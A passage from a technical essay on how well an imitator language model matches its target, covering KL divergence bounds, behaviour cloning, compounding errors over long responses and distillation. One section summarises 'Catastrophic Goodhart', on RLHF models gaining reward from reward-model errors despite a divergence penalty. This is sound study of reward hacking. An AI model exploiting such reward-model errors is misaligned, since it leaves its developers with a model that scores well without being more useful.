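### From squared error to divergence

Two answers per question determine the average squared error but not the divergence. For example, the imitator might still predict one half for every coin, but with 32 per cent of the coins always landing heads, 32 per cent always landing tails and the rest fair. Both flips are again heads 41 per cent of the time, so pairs of flips can't distinguish this collection from the two biased coins. But the average divergence is 0.444 nats instead of 0.368, which are the highest and lowest values consistent with such pairs. Distinguishing the collections takes at least four flips per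 coin, which are all heads 34.3 per cent of the time in the new collection and 32.8 per cent in the old one.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to any number of answers per question. Their imitator predicts a collection of distributions for each group of questions, such as "half the coins at 0.9 and half at 0.1". If the predicted collection matches the real one, its average entropy equals the target's average entropy over the group, and the average KL divergence from its members to their mean equals the imitator's divergence. As with pairs, these averages don't determine the entropy or divergence for any one question in the group.

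This method takes a lot of data, because Ahdritz and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the number of possible tallies of the answers. Ten answers to a yes-or-no question have 11 possible tallies, while ten answers to a question with ten options have 92,378. On the same labelled photographs, their entropy estimates became more accurate as they used more labels per image, with a clear gain beyond two. They point out that distillation suits the method well, since the developer can sample the teacher model as often as they like. Other targets can be sampled only once, such as the outcome of a patient's illness.

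Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, show how to check second-order calibration itself for yes-or-no questions, after adding a little random noise to the imitator's reported mean and variance. The error of their estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do much better in this setting. Without the noise or some other restriction, the estimate may not improve at all with more data.

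### Artificial targets

Experimenters who build the target know its probabilities exactly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language. They then trained other models on a million sentences of this language and compared the true and predicted probabilities of 500,000 new sentences.

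The imitators gave the new sentences too little probability on average. Any imperfect imitator must do so, because the average shortfall in log-probability is the forward KL divergence. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off before eliminating it. To find which strings had received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each sentence, such as swapping or deleting tokens. The imitators gave the resulting nonsense too much probability.

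These models were small by current standards, so we can't infer much about newer ones from the size of their errors. LeBrun and colleagues also expected their artificial language to be easier to imitate than a natural one, since it came from the same kind of network as most of the imitators and probably had less structure. An exact measurement on an artificial target is therefore weak evidence about how well a model trained the same way would imitate human writing.

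Chen and colleagues used a newer artificial target, a reasoning task on graphs, to track the divergence and the coverage profile during training. The divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who chose the model with the lowest divergence could therefore get one that covers fewer of the target's responses.

### People as their own benchmark

Researchers who use language models to simulate particular people usually report the models' accuracy and compare it with how often people repeat their own answers. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions and repeated 88 of the questions after two weeks. People matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.7 per cent, which includes partial credit for close numerical answers.

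In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. A model prompted with each person's interview and other survey answers matched that person's first answers 72.8 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent of the participants' own consistency. But always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3 per cent, so the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' consistency.

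An imitator can exceed this benchmark by being a worse copy, although the benchmark is often treated as a ceiling. A person who says "yes" 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, agrees with their earlier answer 68 per cent of the time. An exact copy also scores 68 per cent, while an imitator that always says "yes" scores 80 per cent. Park and colleagues saw something similar in economic games, where participants divided real money. The models they had trained on other participants' choices achieved smaller average errors than any of the prompted simulations by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

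Repeat answers are more useful for estimating entropy. If the two answers to each question are independent draws from the same distribution, the average entropy is at least −ln of the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 79.5 per cent therefore implies an average entropy of at least 0.23 nats per question. An imitator with a loss of 0.60 nats on those questions would then have a divergence of at most 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37 nats.

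Memory and change over time bias this estimate in opposite directions. People who remember their first answer may repeat it for consistency, which raises the agreement and lowers the entropy estimate, so the imitator looks worse than it is. People who change their minds lower the agreement, which makes the imitator look better. If people were certain of every answer on each day but changed one in ten over the two weeks, the formula would give an entropy of at least 0.105 nats, although the true value on either day is zero. A longer gap between the surveys weakens memory but leaves more time for change. Park and colleagues list such drift as a source of inconsistency, along with measurement error and people's uncertainty about their own views, and a single retest can't separate the three. Whether drift should count as entropy depends on whether the target is the person on one day or over the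 whole two weeks.

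## What follows if the divergence is known to be small?

Suppose a developer measures the divergence over whole responses and finds that KL(P‖Q) is 0.02 nats. Most people who rely on the imitator would rather know how much more often it gives bad advice than its target does, or how much worse its average results are. A few standard inequalities use the divergence to bound these differences, provided that no single response can do too much harm. If the imitator answers many different questions, the same bounds hold when the divergence, probabilities and scores are all averaged over the query distribution.

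### The largest change in any probability

Processing responses cannot make the imitator easier to distinguish from its target. This is roughly how Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) describe the data-processing inequality in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. If the same procedure turns every response into something else, such as a grade, a summary or the effects of running a program, the KL divergence between the results is at most the divergence between the responses.

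Grouping answers together can't increase the divergence, because it removes the divergence within each group, which is never negative. In the earlier example, a person answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the imitator's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If someone records only whether the answer was A, the divergence falls from 0.027 to 0.022 nats. The other 0.005 nats came from the difference in how the person and the imitator divide the remaining probability between B and C.

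The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. An event can be any set of responses, such as all those that recommend surgery. In the example, TV is 0.1, the difference for answer A. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short proof. Take the event with the largest difference, and call its probability p under the target and q under the imitator. If we record only whether this event happened, there are just two outcomes, and the divergence between them is

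kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This two-outcome divergence is at most the full divergence, by the data-processing inequality. Hold q fixed and treat the two-outcome divergence as a function of p. Its value and slope are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is at least 4 because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The function is therefore at least 2(p − q)² everywhere. So the full KL divergence is at least 2·TV², and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality. In the three-answer example, the inequality shows that TV is at most 0.116, close to the true value of 0.1.

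Pinsker's inequality is useless from 2 nats upwards, because there it only limits TV to 1 or more, and TV can't exceed 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives some information:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Let B be the sum of √(P(y)·Q(y)) over all responses, which is 1 when the distributions are equal and 0 when they have no response in common. By Jensen's inequality, B is at least e^(−KL/2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, TV² is at most 1 − B². Together, these show that TV² is at most 1 − e^(−KL).

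| KL divergence (nats) | Limit on TV from Pinsker | Limit on TV from Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 3 | none | 0.975 |

Pinsker's bound is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to 1.594 nats and looser above that, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). For large divergences, a slightly weaker form of Bretagnolle–Huber, due to Alexandre Tsybakov, is easier to read. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives it as TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL), so the overlap between the two distributions, 1 − TV, is at least ½e^(−KL). At 10 nats, this guarantees an overlap of only about 0.00002.

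Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence can allow a much larger difference in an event's probability. A divergence of 0.0002 nats, for example, is compatible with an event being one percentage point more likely under the imitator. That difference would be large for an event that the target almost never causes. Sharper limits exist for rare events, and they depend on the direction of the divergence.

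### Judges, scores and repeated samples

Suppose a judge sees one response and has to guess whether the target or the imitator wrote it. By Le Cam's lemma, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states, the probabilities of the two possible errors add up to at least 1 − TV. The best judge names whichever system gives the response the higher probability. If both systems are equally likely to have written it, this judge is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is at most 55 per cent at a divergence of 0.02 nats.

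The limit applies to judges with unlimited time and computing power, even those who know P and Q exactly. A small divergence is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity than human observers failing to notice a difference in a conversation. The differences that Yudkowsky worried observers would miss also count towards the divergence.

By similar reasoning, if every response has a score between 0 and R, the average scores under the imitator and the target differ by at most R·TV. The proof uses a device from Gerchinovitz and colleagues. If we draw a number uniformly between 0 and R after each response, the probability that it falls below the score is the average score divided by R. The difference in average scores is therefore R times the difference in the probability of this event, which is at most TV. With a divergence of 0.02 nats and a 100-point scale, the averages differ by at most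 10 points.

The guarantee holds even if nobody can compute the score, which could be the quality of a medical recommendation as a panel of experts would rate it after ten years of follow-up. This is an advantage over testing, which covers only the scores that somebody thought of and could measure.

A judge can do better by seeing more responses. The divergence for n independent responses is n times as large as for one, so n·KL replaces KL in both inequalities (*Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination*, 2023). To be right 95 per cent of the time, a judge needs a TV of 0.9, which by Bretagnolle–Huber requires at least 1.66/KL responses. That is at least 84 responses for a KL of 0.02 nats per response, and about 8,300 for 0.0002 nats.

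These are minimum numbers, and a judge may need far more responses to catch some imitators with the same divergence. Suppose the target mentions a certain drug in one response out of 1,000, the imitator does so once in a trillion, and they are otherwise identical. The divergence is again about 0.02 nats. But only a mention of the drug can distinguish them, and the judge has to read about 2,300 of the target's responses to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

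### What enough training data guarantees

The guarantees so far take the divergence as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead derive a guarantee from the amount of training data. They study behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to act by imitating recordings of an expert. Behaviour cloning with a cross-entropy loss includes ordinary language-model training, where each token is an action and each whole response is one recording.

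Their guarantee uses the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q:

D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

It ranges from 0 to 2 and lies between TV² and the KL divergence. In the three-answer example it is 0.014. Suppose the developer picks the model with the lowest training loss from a class of |Π| candidates, and suppose that one of the candidates is an exact copy of the target. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over n recorded responses,

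D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

Neither the loss nor the target's entropy appears in this formula. Because the class is assumed to contain the target, the developer doesn't need to know how much of the loss is error. If no candidate matches the target exactly, the limit gains an extra term for the misspecification.

The proof starts with a candidate at squared distance D² from the target. Over the target's responses, the average of √(candidate's probability / target's probability) is 1 − D²/2. For n independent responses, the product of these square roots therefore averages (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Training can select this candidate over the exact copy only if the candidate gives the recorded responses at least as much probability, so that the product is at least 1. Because the product is never negative, the chance of this is at most the product's average. Adding up these chances over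 all the candidates gives at most |Π|·e^(−nD²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ at 1 per cent, D² is at most 0.0037, so TV is at most 0.061. The formula requires far more data for a large neural network. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and guaranteeing that D² is at most 0.01 would take about 2.2 trillion recordings. Foster and colleagues also prove versions that count nearly identical models as one, and these can require far less data, but they may not come close to explaining how well real language models learn.

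The guarantee is for Hellinger distance because KL can be infinite even after good training. In the earlier example, where the training set misses a one-in-a-thousand answer, the KL divergence is infinite but D² is only about 0.001. A small Hellinger distance therefore implies less than a small KL divergence does. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) shows that KL is at most a constant multiple of D² if and only if the same is true of the part of KL that comes from responses more than four times as probable under the target as under the imitator.

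### Why random targets are harder to copy

Foster and colleagues prove that if a target always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's expected total reward is at most 4R·D² below the target's, where the total always lies between 0 and R. With D² at 0.0037, the loss is at most 1.5 per cent of R, compared with 6.1 per cent under the general limit, R·TV. A hundred times as much data would reduce these limits to 0.015 and 0.61 per cent.

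The improvement comes from how easy the mistakes are to detect. Suppose the target always answers "yes", while the imitator does so 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives an answer the target never gives. TV and D² are then both about 0.01. Now suppose the target answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the imitator says "yes" 51 per cent of the time. TV is still 0.01, but D² is only about 0.0001, so exposing a bad candidate takes about a hundred times as many recordings of the target.

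When the target takes many steps, one wrong step may lead the imitator into situations that the recordings don't cover. The proof handles this by considering the probability that the target and the imitator, facing the same situations, would ever choose different actions. Until they first disagree, it makes no difference which of them is in control, so this probability is the same whether the situations come from the target's run or the imitator's. The probability is at most 4D², and the lost reward is at most R times the probability. The bound has no separate factor for the number of steps because D² already compares whole runs.

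For a target that acts at random, the limit is roughly

lost reward ≤ √(6σ²·D²) + a multiple of R·D²

where the multiple grows only logarithmically and σ² measures how much the target's random choices affect its expected total reward. Since D² shrinks as 1/n, the first term shrinks only as 1/√n. A hundred times as much data then reduces the loss by a factor of ten.

No training method could avoid this in general. Foster and colleagues construct two targets that choose between two options, one picking the first with probability ½ + Δ and the other with probability ½ − Δ. The reward may favour either option, and the recordings don't show which, so the learner can lose reward by estimating the probability either too high or too low. With Δ at 0.01, the divergence between the two targets is 0.0008 nats per choice, and identifying the target with 95 per cent reliability would take over 2,000 recorded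 choices. Halving Δ quadruples that number. The result holds even if the learner can ask the target for advice during training.

People are random targets, so the slower rate applies to imitating them. But only randomness that affects the reward counts towards σ². For example, someone might word the answer to a sum in a hundred ways but always get the number right. Their answers have high entropy, but σ² is zero if the reward depends only on the number.

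Foster and colleagues tested their theory on four tasks, using neural networks as experts. Each imitator started from random parameters but had the same architecture as its expert, so the class contained the target. For Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, they varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at about 1. The lost reward hardly depended on length in Walker2d and was slightly smaller for longer runs in Beamrider.

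In a third task, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and the imitator lost more reward on longer strings. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because longer strings require a more complex expert, and hence a larger class of candidates. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, rose with length. On a simple driving task, both the lost reward and this measure rose less steeply. These results fit the explanation, although the measure is only a proxy for the quantity in the theory.

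Another experiment tracked one Walker2d imitator through training and compared its reward with an estimate of its Hellinger distance from the expert. The distance predicted reward well, as did the cross-entropy loss on new recordings. When the imitator was trained with squared error instead, some versions of it had nearly equal losses but quite different rewards, while the Hellinger distance still predicted reward well. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task, with a deterministic expert.

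### When one response can do enormous damage

All these limits on average scores contain R, the gap between the best and worst possible score. In the earlier example, a server loses its only backup once in a million runs under the target and once in a thousand under the imitator. The forward KL divergence is about 0.001 nats, and a judge who sees one run can do little better than guess which of the two produced it. If a lost backup costs $10 million, the average loss per run is $10 under the target and $10,000 under the imitator. A developer who knew only the divergence could use Pinsker's inequality to show that the difference is at most about $223,000 per run, which is correct but too large to be reassuring.

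If the harm a response can do is unbounded, a small forward KL does not bound the average harm. An imitator could, with probability 0.001, give a disastrous response that its target would never give, and otherwise sample from the target's distribution. The forward KL would be −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, however bad the disaster is.

The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), can do better with the help of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let h(y) be the harm from response y. For any positive number λ,

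average of h under Q ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^(λh) under P)] / λ

To prove the inequality, we multiply each of the target's probabilities by e^(λh(y)) and rescale them to add up to 1. The divergence from Q to this new distribution equals KL(Q‖P) − λ·(average of h under Q) + ln(average of e^(λh) under P). Since a KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality.

For the server, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0059 nats, and with the best choice of λ the right-hand side is $10,000, which equals the imitator's average loss. The inequality can also apply to harms with no upper limit. If the harm under the target follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the imitator's average harm exceeds the target's by at most s·√(2·KL(Q‖P)). When KL(Q‖P) is 0.02 nats, this limit is a fifth of a standard deviation.

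The developer has to know the average of e^(λh) under the target, which is hard to estimate from samples. McAllester and Stratos point out that extremely rare events can dominate such averages, and samples usually don't contain these events. If an event has a probability of at most 1/N, N samples miss it at least a quarter of the time. In 100,000 runs of the target's server, there is a 90 per cent chance that no backup is lost. If none is lost, the developer would estimate the average as 1 for every λ, and could make the apparent limit on the harm as close to zero as they liked by choosing a larger λ.

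### Heavy-tailed harms

If the harm h is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, the average of e^(λh) is infinite for every positive λ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this affects a guarantee based on divergence. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty on the divergence from the new model to the original one, hoping to limit the effect of errors in the scores. Here the original model is P and the new one is Q, so the penalty is on KL(Q‖P).

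Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are new models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the original. The same mathematics applies to harm. Their construction raises the probability that harm exceeds a very high level t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities of outcomes unchanged within each range, above and below t. The outcomes above t contribute at least c to the average harm, because each is worse than t. The divergence is about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t, and for a heavy tail this goes to zero as t grows.

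For example, suppose the target's harm exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, so its average harm is 2. With c = 100, the construction gives the following imitators.

| Level t | Target's probability of exceeding t | Imitator's probability | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Imitator's average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−6 | 0.1 | 1.06 | about 202 |
| 1 million | 10^−12 | 10^−4 | 0.0017 | about 202 |
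| 1 billion | 10^−18 | 10^−7 | 0.0000024 | about 202 |

The imitator in the last row does something unusually harmful once in ten million responses, so no realistic test would catch this, yet its average harm is a hundred times the target's. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed harms, such as the normal distribution above, the change in average harm goes to zero as the divergence does.

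Their main worry is that all the extra reward could come from errors in the reward model, leaving the new model no more useful than the original. To test how likely this is, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The problem seems unlikely with these reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

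Light-tailed scores don't imply light-tailed consequences. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns, which are known to be heavy-tailed. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its worst possible score is finite, but that score can still be too large for a limit such as R·TV to be useful. A developer can always cap the score, for instance by counting every trading loss above $1 million as $1 million, but the guarantee then doesn't limit how far losses go beyond the cap.

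Sometimes the server's operator can reduce the harm itself. If the operator keeps a second backup elsewhere and can restore from it for $1,000, the imitator still deletes the first backup a thousand times as often as its target does, but this adds only about $1 to the average loss per run.

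## Does a small divergence per step stay small over long responses and repeated use?

The guarantees so far use the divergence over whole responses, but developers usually report a language model's loss per token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens, and at that level the standard inequalities guarantee almost nothing.

### Adding up the steps

A model Q that writes one token at a time gives a response the probability Q(y_1)·Q(y_2 | y_1)·Q(y_3 | y_1, y_2) and so on, and the target P's probability factors in the same way. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the log-ratio of P to Q for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over the target's responses shows that the divergence over whole responses exactly equals the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the tokens before it. Those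 earlier tokens always come from the target. This equality is the chain rule behind Amini and colleagues' estimator.

At 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, and beyond that Pinsker's inequality no longer gives a useful bound on the total variation distance. The scaling curves for Chinchilla implied an error of 0.157 to 0.247 nats per token, depending on the fit. At that rate, the total reaches 2 nats after 8 to 13 tokens.

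When a bound is vacuous, the actual difference can be large but need not be. Suppose the target writes lists of 1,000 words, each with two accepted spellings, and independently picks either spelling half the time. An imitator that picks the first spelling 57 per cent of the time diverges by 0.01 nats per word, or 10 nats per list. The total variation distance (TV) between their lists is about 0.97, so counting the spellings in a list nearly always shows which of the two wrote it.

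Another imitator copies its target exactly, except after one opening that begins 1 per cent of responses. After that opening it goes badly wrong and diverges by 1 nat per token, or about 1,000 nats per response. The average over all responses is again 10 nats, but TV is at most 0.01. So TV can be close to 1 or close to 0 at the same divergence. TV also doesn't determine which imitator is worse, since the spellings are harmless and the rare failures may not be.

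### Acting on one's own output

In use, an imitator continues from its own earlier tokens, so a single bad token can lead it into situations that the training data never covered. Suppose the target always acts the same way in the same situation. In the situations that the target reaches, the imitator acts differently with probability ε per step, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected extra loss over T steps would be at most Tε. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that it can grow as T²ε because mistakes do affect later steps.

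*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, all T − t + 1 steps from t to the final step T are wrong, and summing over t gives an expected total of at most T²ε wrong steps. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected number is about 4.9, against 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. With 200 steps it is about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

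The same thing can happen in text. Suppose a target repeats one symbol forever, and an imitator copies the previous symbol but makes an error once in a thousand times. After an error, it keeps copying the wrong symbol until it makes another, so on average about 4.7 of the first 100 symbols are wrong.

One remedy is to train the imitator on the situations it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces a method for this called DAgger. The imitator acts, the target supplies the right action for every situation that comes up, and the imitator retrains on all the data collected so far. If the imitator's error rate in its own situations is ε, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the target takes over immediately afterwards. For a driver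 who can steer back onto the road in a few steps, u is small, but when a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Foster and colleagues found that ordinary imitation can also avoid the T² factor when the target is in the model class. The older argument bounds the error rate per step and multiplies it by T to bound the chance of any mistake in a run. It then multiplies by the total reward that a mistake could lose, which may also grow with T. Their theorem directly bounds the chance of any mistake in a run, which removes one factor of T.

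This result is consistent with the 2020 paper, which proves that no algorithm can beat T² without further assumptions, even if it can query the target during training. The improvement depends on the class of candidates. If every step has its own rule, the logarithm of the number of candidates is proportional to T, so the bound regains a factor of T. Language models use the same parameters at every position, so the better result can apply to them if some setting of those parameters matches the target.

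### Students that cannot match their teachers

That condition usually fails in distillation, where the student is often smaller than its teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, using the squared Hellinger distance between student and teacher over whole responses. Even with unlimited data, cross-entropy training can select a student whose distance is larger than that of the best student in the class by a factor proportional to the length of the response.

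One of their constructions shows why. Responses are 100 tokens long, and training can produce either of two imitators, each of which fails on one rare kind of prompt and is otherwise perfect.

| | Imitator A | Imitator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts it handles badly | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| What goes wrong on them | Each token is right only 10% of the time | The first token is wrong 20% of the time |
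| Share of all responses that are wrong | 0.01% | 0.46% |
| Forward KL in nats | 0.023 | 0.005 |

Training picks B, although B is wrong 46 times as often as A, because A gives the right response a probability of 10^−100 on its bad prompts, for a loss of 230 nats each. The loss keeps growing as that probability shrinks, even though the response is already entirely wrong. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the same construction makes B's bad prompts ten times as common, and training still picks B when it is wrong 460 times as often as A.

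Changing the loss doesn't remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor can grow in proportion to length for any method that fits the steps one after another, including every loss that is a sum over tokens, when each step has its own parameters. They acknowledge that their proof uses a target that the best student misses by only 2^−T. At 100 tokens, even a hundred times that distance is far too small to matter, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that practical losses must fail badly. They also describe a method that compares whole responses and keeps the factor constant, but it has to test every candidate against every other, which is impractical for large models.

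The result also depends on the measure. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, judge the student by forward KL over whole responses, which cross-entropy training minimises. They assume a limit on how far any student underrates a token. Training then gets within a constant factor of the lowest KL in the class, whatever the length, plus an error due to finite data. That error grows in proportion to length, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable. They conclude that the growing factor in the earlier work is an artefact of the Hellinger distance.

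In the table, B has the lower KL, so training does what Xu and colleagues say it should. But a person relying on the imitator probably cares more about how often it is wrong, and by that measure the factor does grow with length. Even a constant factor is less reassuring than it sounds, because the lowest KL in the class is a sum over tokens and tends to grow with length too.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, similarly warn that the constants in their guarantees may grow with length, even though length doesn't appear in the formulas. They also show that training on the student's own output can fail when the student is limited. Their example has two students and only two steps. The bad student keeps visiting a situation that the good one would handle terribly but almost never reach. The good student therefore looks worse when scored on the bad student's runs,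 and training never switches to it. Their correction gives less weight to situations that the candidate being evaluated would rarely reach.

### Long responses with good coverage

A large divergence over a long response may come from a small share of responses, as in the example of the one bad opening. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues can detect this. Let Cov_N be the share of the target's responses that the imitator underrates by a factor of N or more, so that coverage is good when Cov_N is small. The divergence limits it. For any N above e,

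Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q) / ln(N/e)

To see why, let r = P(y)/Q(y). The quantity ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, and its average over the target's responses is at most the KL divergence, because the average of 1/r is at most 1. For every response with r ≥ N, the quantity is at least ln N − 1 = ln(N/e). The share of such responses times ln(N/e) therefore can't exceed the divergence.

With a divergence of 0.5 nats, the imitator underrates at most 8.5 per cent of the target's responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. With 10 nats, the limit falls to 10 per cent only for a factor of about 10^44, so this inequality is also too weak to be useful for long responses. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the share of responses underrated by a factor of N or more, called the coverage profile Cov_N, directly from the training data. If the class contains the target, their bound shrinks roughly in proportion to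 1/n with n recordings and has no explicit factor for length. They also show that the divergence can grow with the response length T. They construct a one-parameter class in which, for some target, any method of choosing an imitator from the class leaves a divergence of at least T/(4n) with probability at least a quarter.

In one experiment, small transformers had to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Only one path was valid in 94 per cent of the graphs. Another 5 per cent had two usable nodes in half of the layers, and the target chose between them by a rule too hard to learn from the data. In the last 1 per cent, the target picked one of 16 valid paths at random. After training on 512,000 examples, the divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile hardly depended on it.

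A rough calculation explains the pattern. If the imitator guesses at each fork in the hard graphs, each of those forks adds ln 2 nats to the divergence. Averaged over all graphs, the total is 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 nats for the three lengths. But at every length, the imitator underestimates the probability of the target's path by a factor of at least 10 in the same 5 per cent of graphs. The researchers designed the mixture to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that length can increase the divergence without reducing coverage, but not that it usually does.

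Coverage matters most when someone can draw many responses and pick the best. In the experiment where coverage worsened as the divergence fell, the target followed one rule in 90 per cent of graphs and the opposite rule in the rest, and the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of graph. In the simplest version, an imitator that gives both answers equal probability has a divergence of 0.69 nats, and the right answer always gets half the probability it has under the target. If the imitator splits the probability 90 to 10 instead, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats, but in a tenth of the graphs the right answer gets only a tenth of its probability under the target. Training favours the 90 to 10 split because its divergence is lower. Chen and colleagues found that coverage predicted success better than the divergence did when the number of attempts was large.

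Good coverage is a weak guarantee of safety because it puts no useful limit on what else the imitator does. Suppose an imitator gives a terrible response 90 per cent of the time and otherwise copies its target exactly. It gives each of the target's responses a tenth of the probability that the target does, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 10. A user who could draw 50 responses and reliably check them would almost always find a good one, but a user who takes the first response would usually get a terrible one.

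### Tests of limited complexity

Total variation allows for a judge with unlimited computing power who reads the whole response. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers weaker judges. Each is a test that takes an opening from one of the target's documents and the next k tokens, written by either the target or the imitator, and outputs yes or no. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the target's tokens and for the imitator's, averaged over positions in the document.

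If the divergence is c nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage of any such test on a window of k tokens to √(kc/2), regardless of the document's length. At 0.01 nats per token and a window of 20 tokens, the limit is 0.32.

Their main theorem applies even when the divergence is unknown. If some test has an advantage of α, a developer could cut the imitator's loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token by making continuations that the test associates with the imitator slightly less likely. If the test is a small neural network, a slightly larger imitator can include it. So if the best imitator of a slightly larger size has a loss less than ε²/(4k) lower, no such test has an advantage above ε. The target's entropy cancels in this comparison, as it does in any comparison of two imitators of the same target.

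For a window of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the difference to look for is only 0.000025 nats per token. The theorem also covers only recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each network size. It guarantees an imitator of moderate size, but that imitator may need exponentially many steps per token. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some targets. For example, a small program can check the prime factors of a large number, but producing them from the number alone is believed to be intractable.

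Every window in the definition follows text written by the target, so the theorem covers only the next k tokens after such text. It does not cover the thousandth token of a response that the imitator has written alone, by which point errors may have compounded.

### A hundred calls to the same imitator

The chain rule also applies to iterated amplification, where a person answers a question by asking a model subquestions. Each call to the model takes the place of a token, and later subquestions can depend on earlier answers. If the person makes 100 calls and the model diverges from its target by 0.01 nats per call, the whole transcript diverges by 1 nat. The final answer depends only on the transcript, so it diverges by at most 1 nat.

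Pinsker's inequality then limits TV to 0.71. Adding the separate limits of 0.07 for each of 100 calls gives 7, which is uninformative because TV cannot exceed 1. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 over 100 calls, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats per call.

All this assumes that 0.01 nats is the average over the questions the person asks when the target has answered all the earlier ones. A developer is more likely to know the average over the training questions. If no question is more than ten times as common in use as in training, the average in use could be up to ten times the training average, and the transcript could diverge by 10 nats. If the person asks questions that never appear in training, the training average sets no limit on the average in use.

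### Successive rounds of distillation

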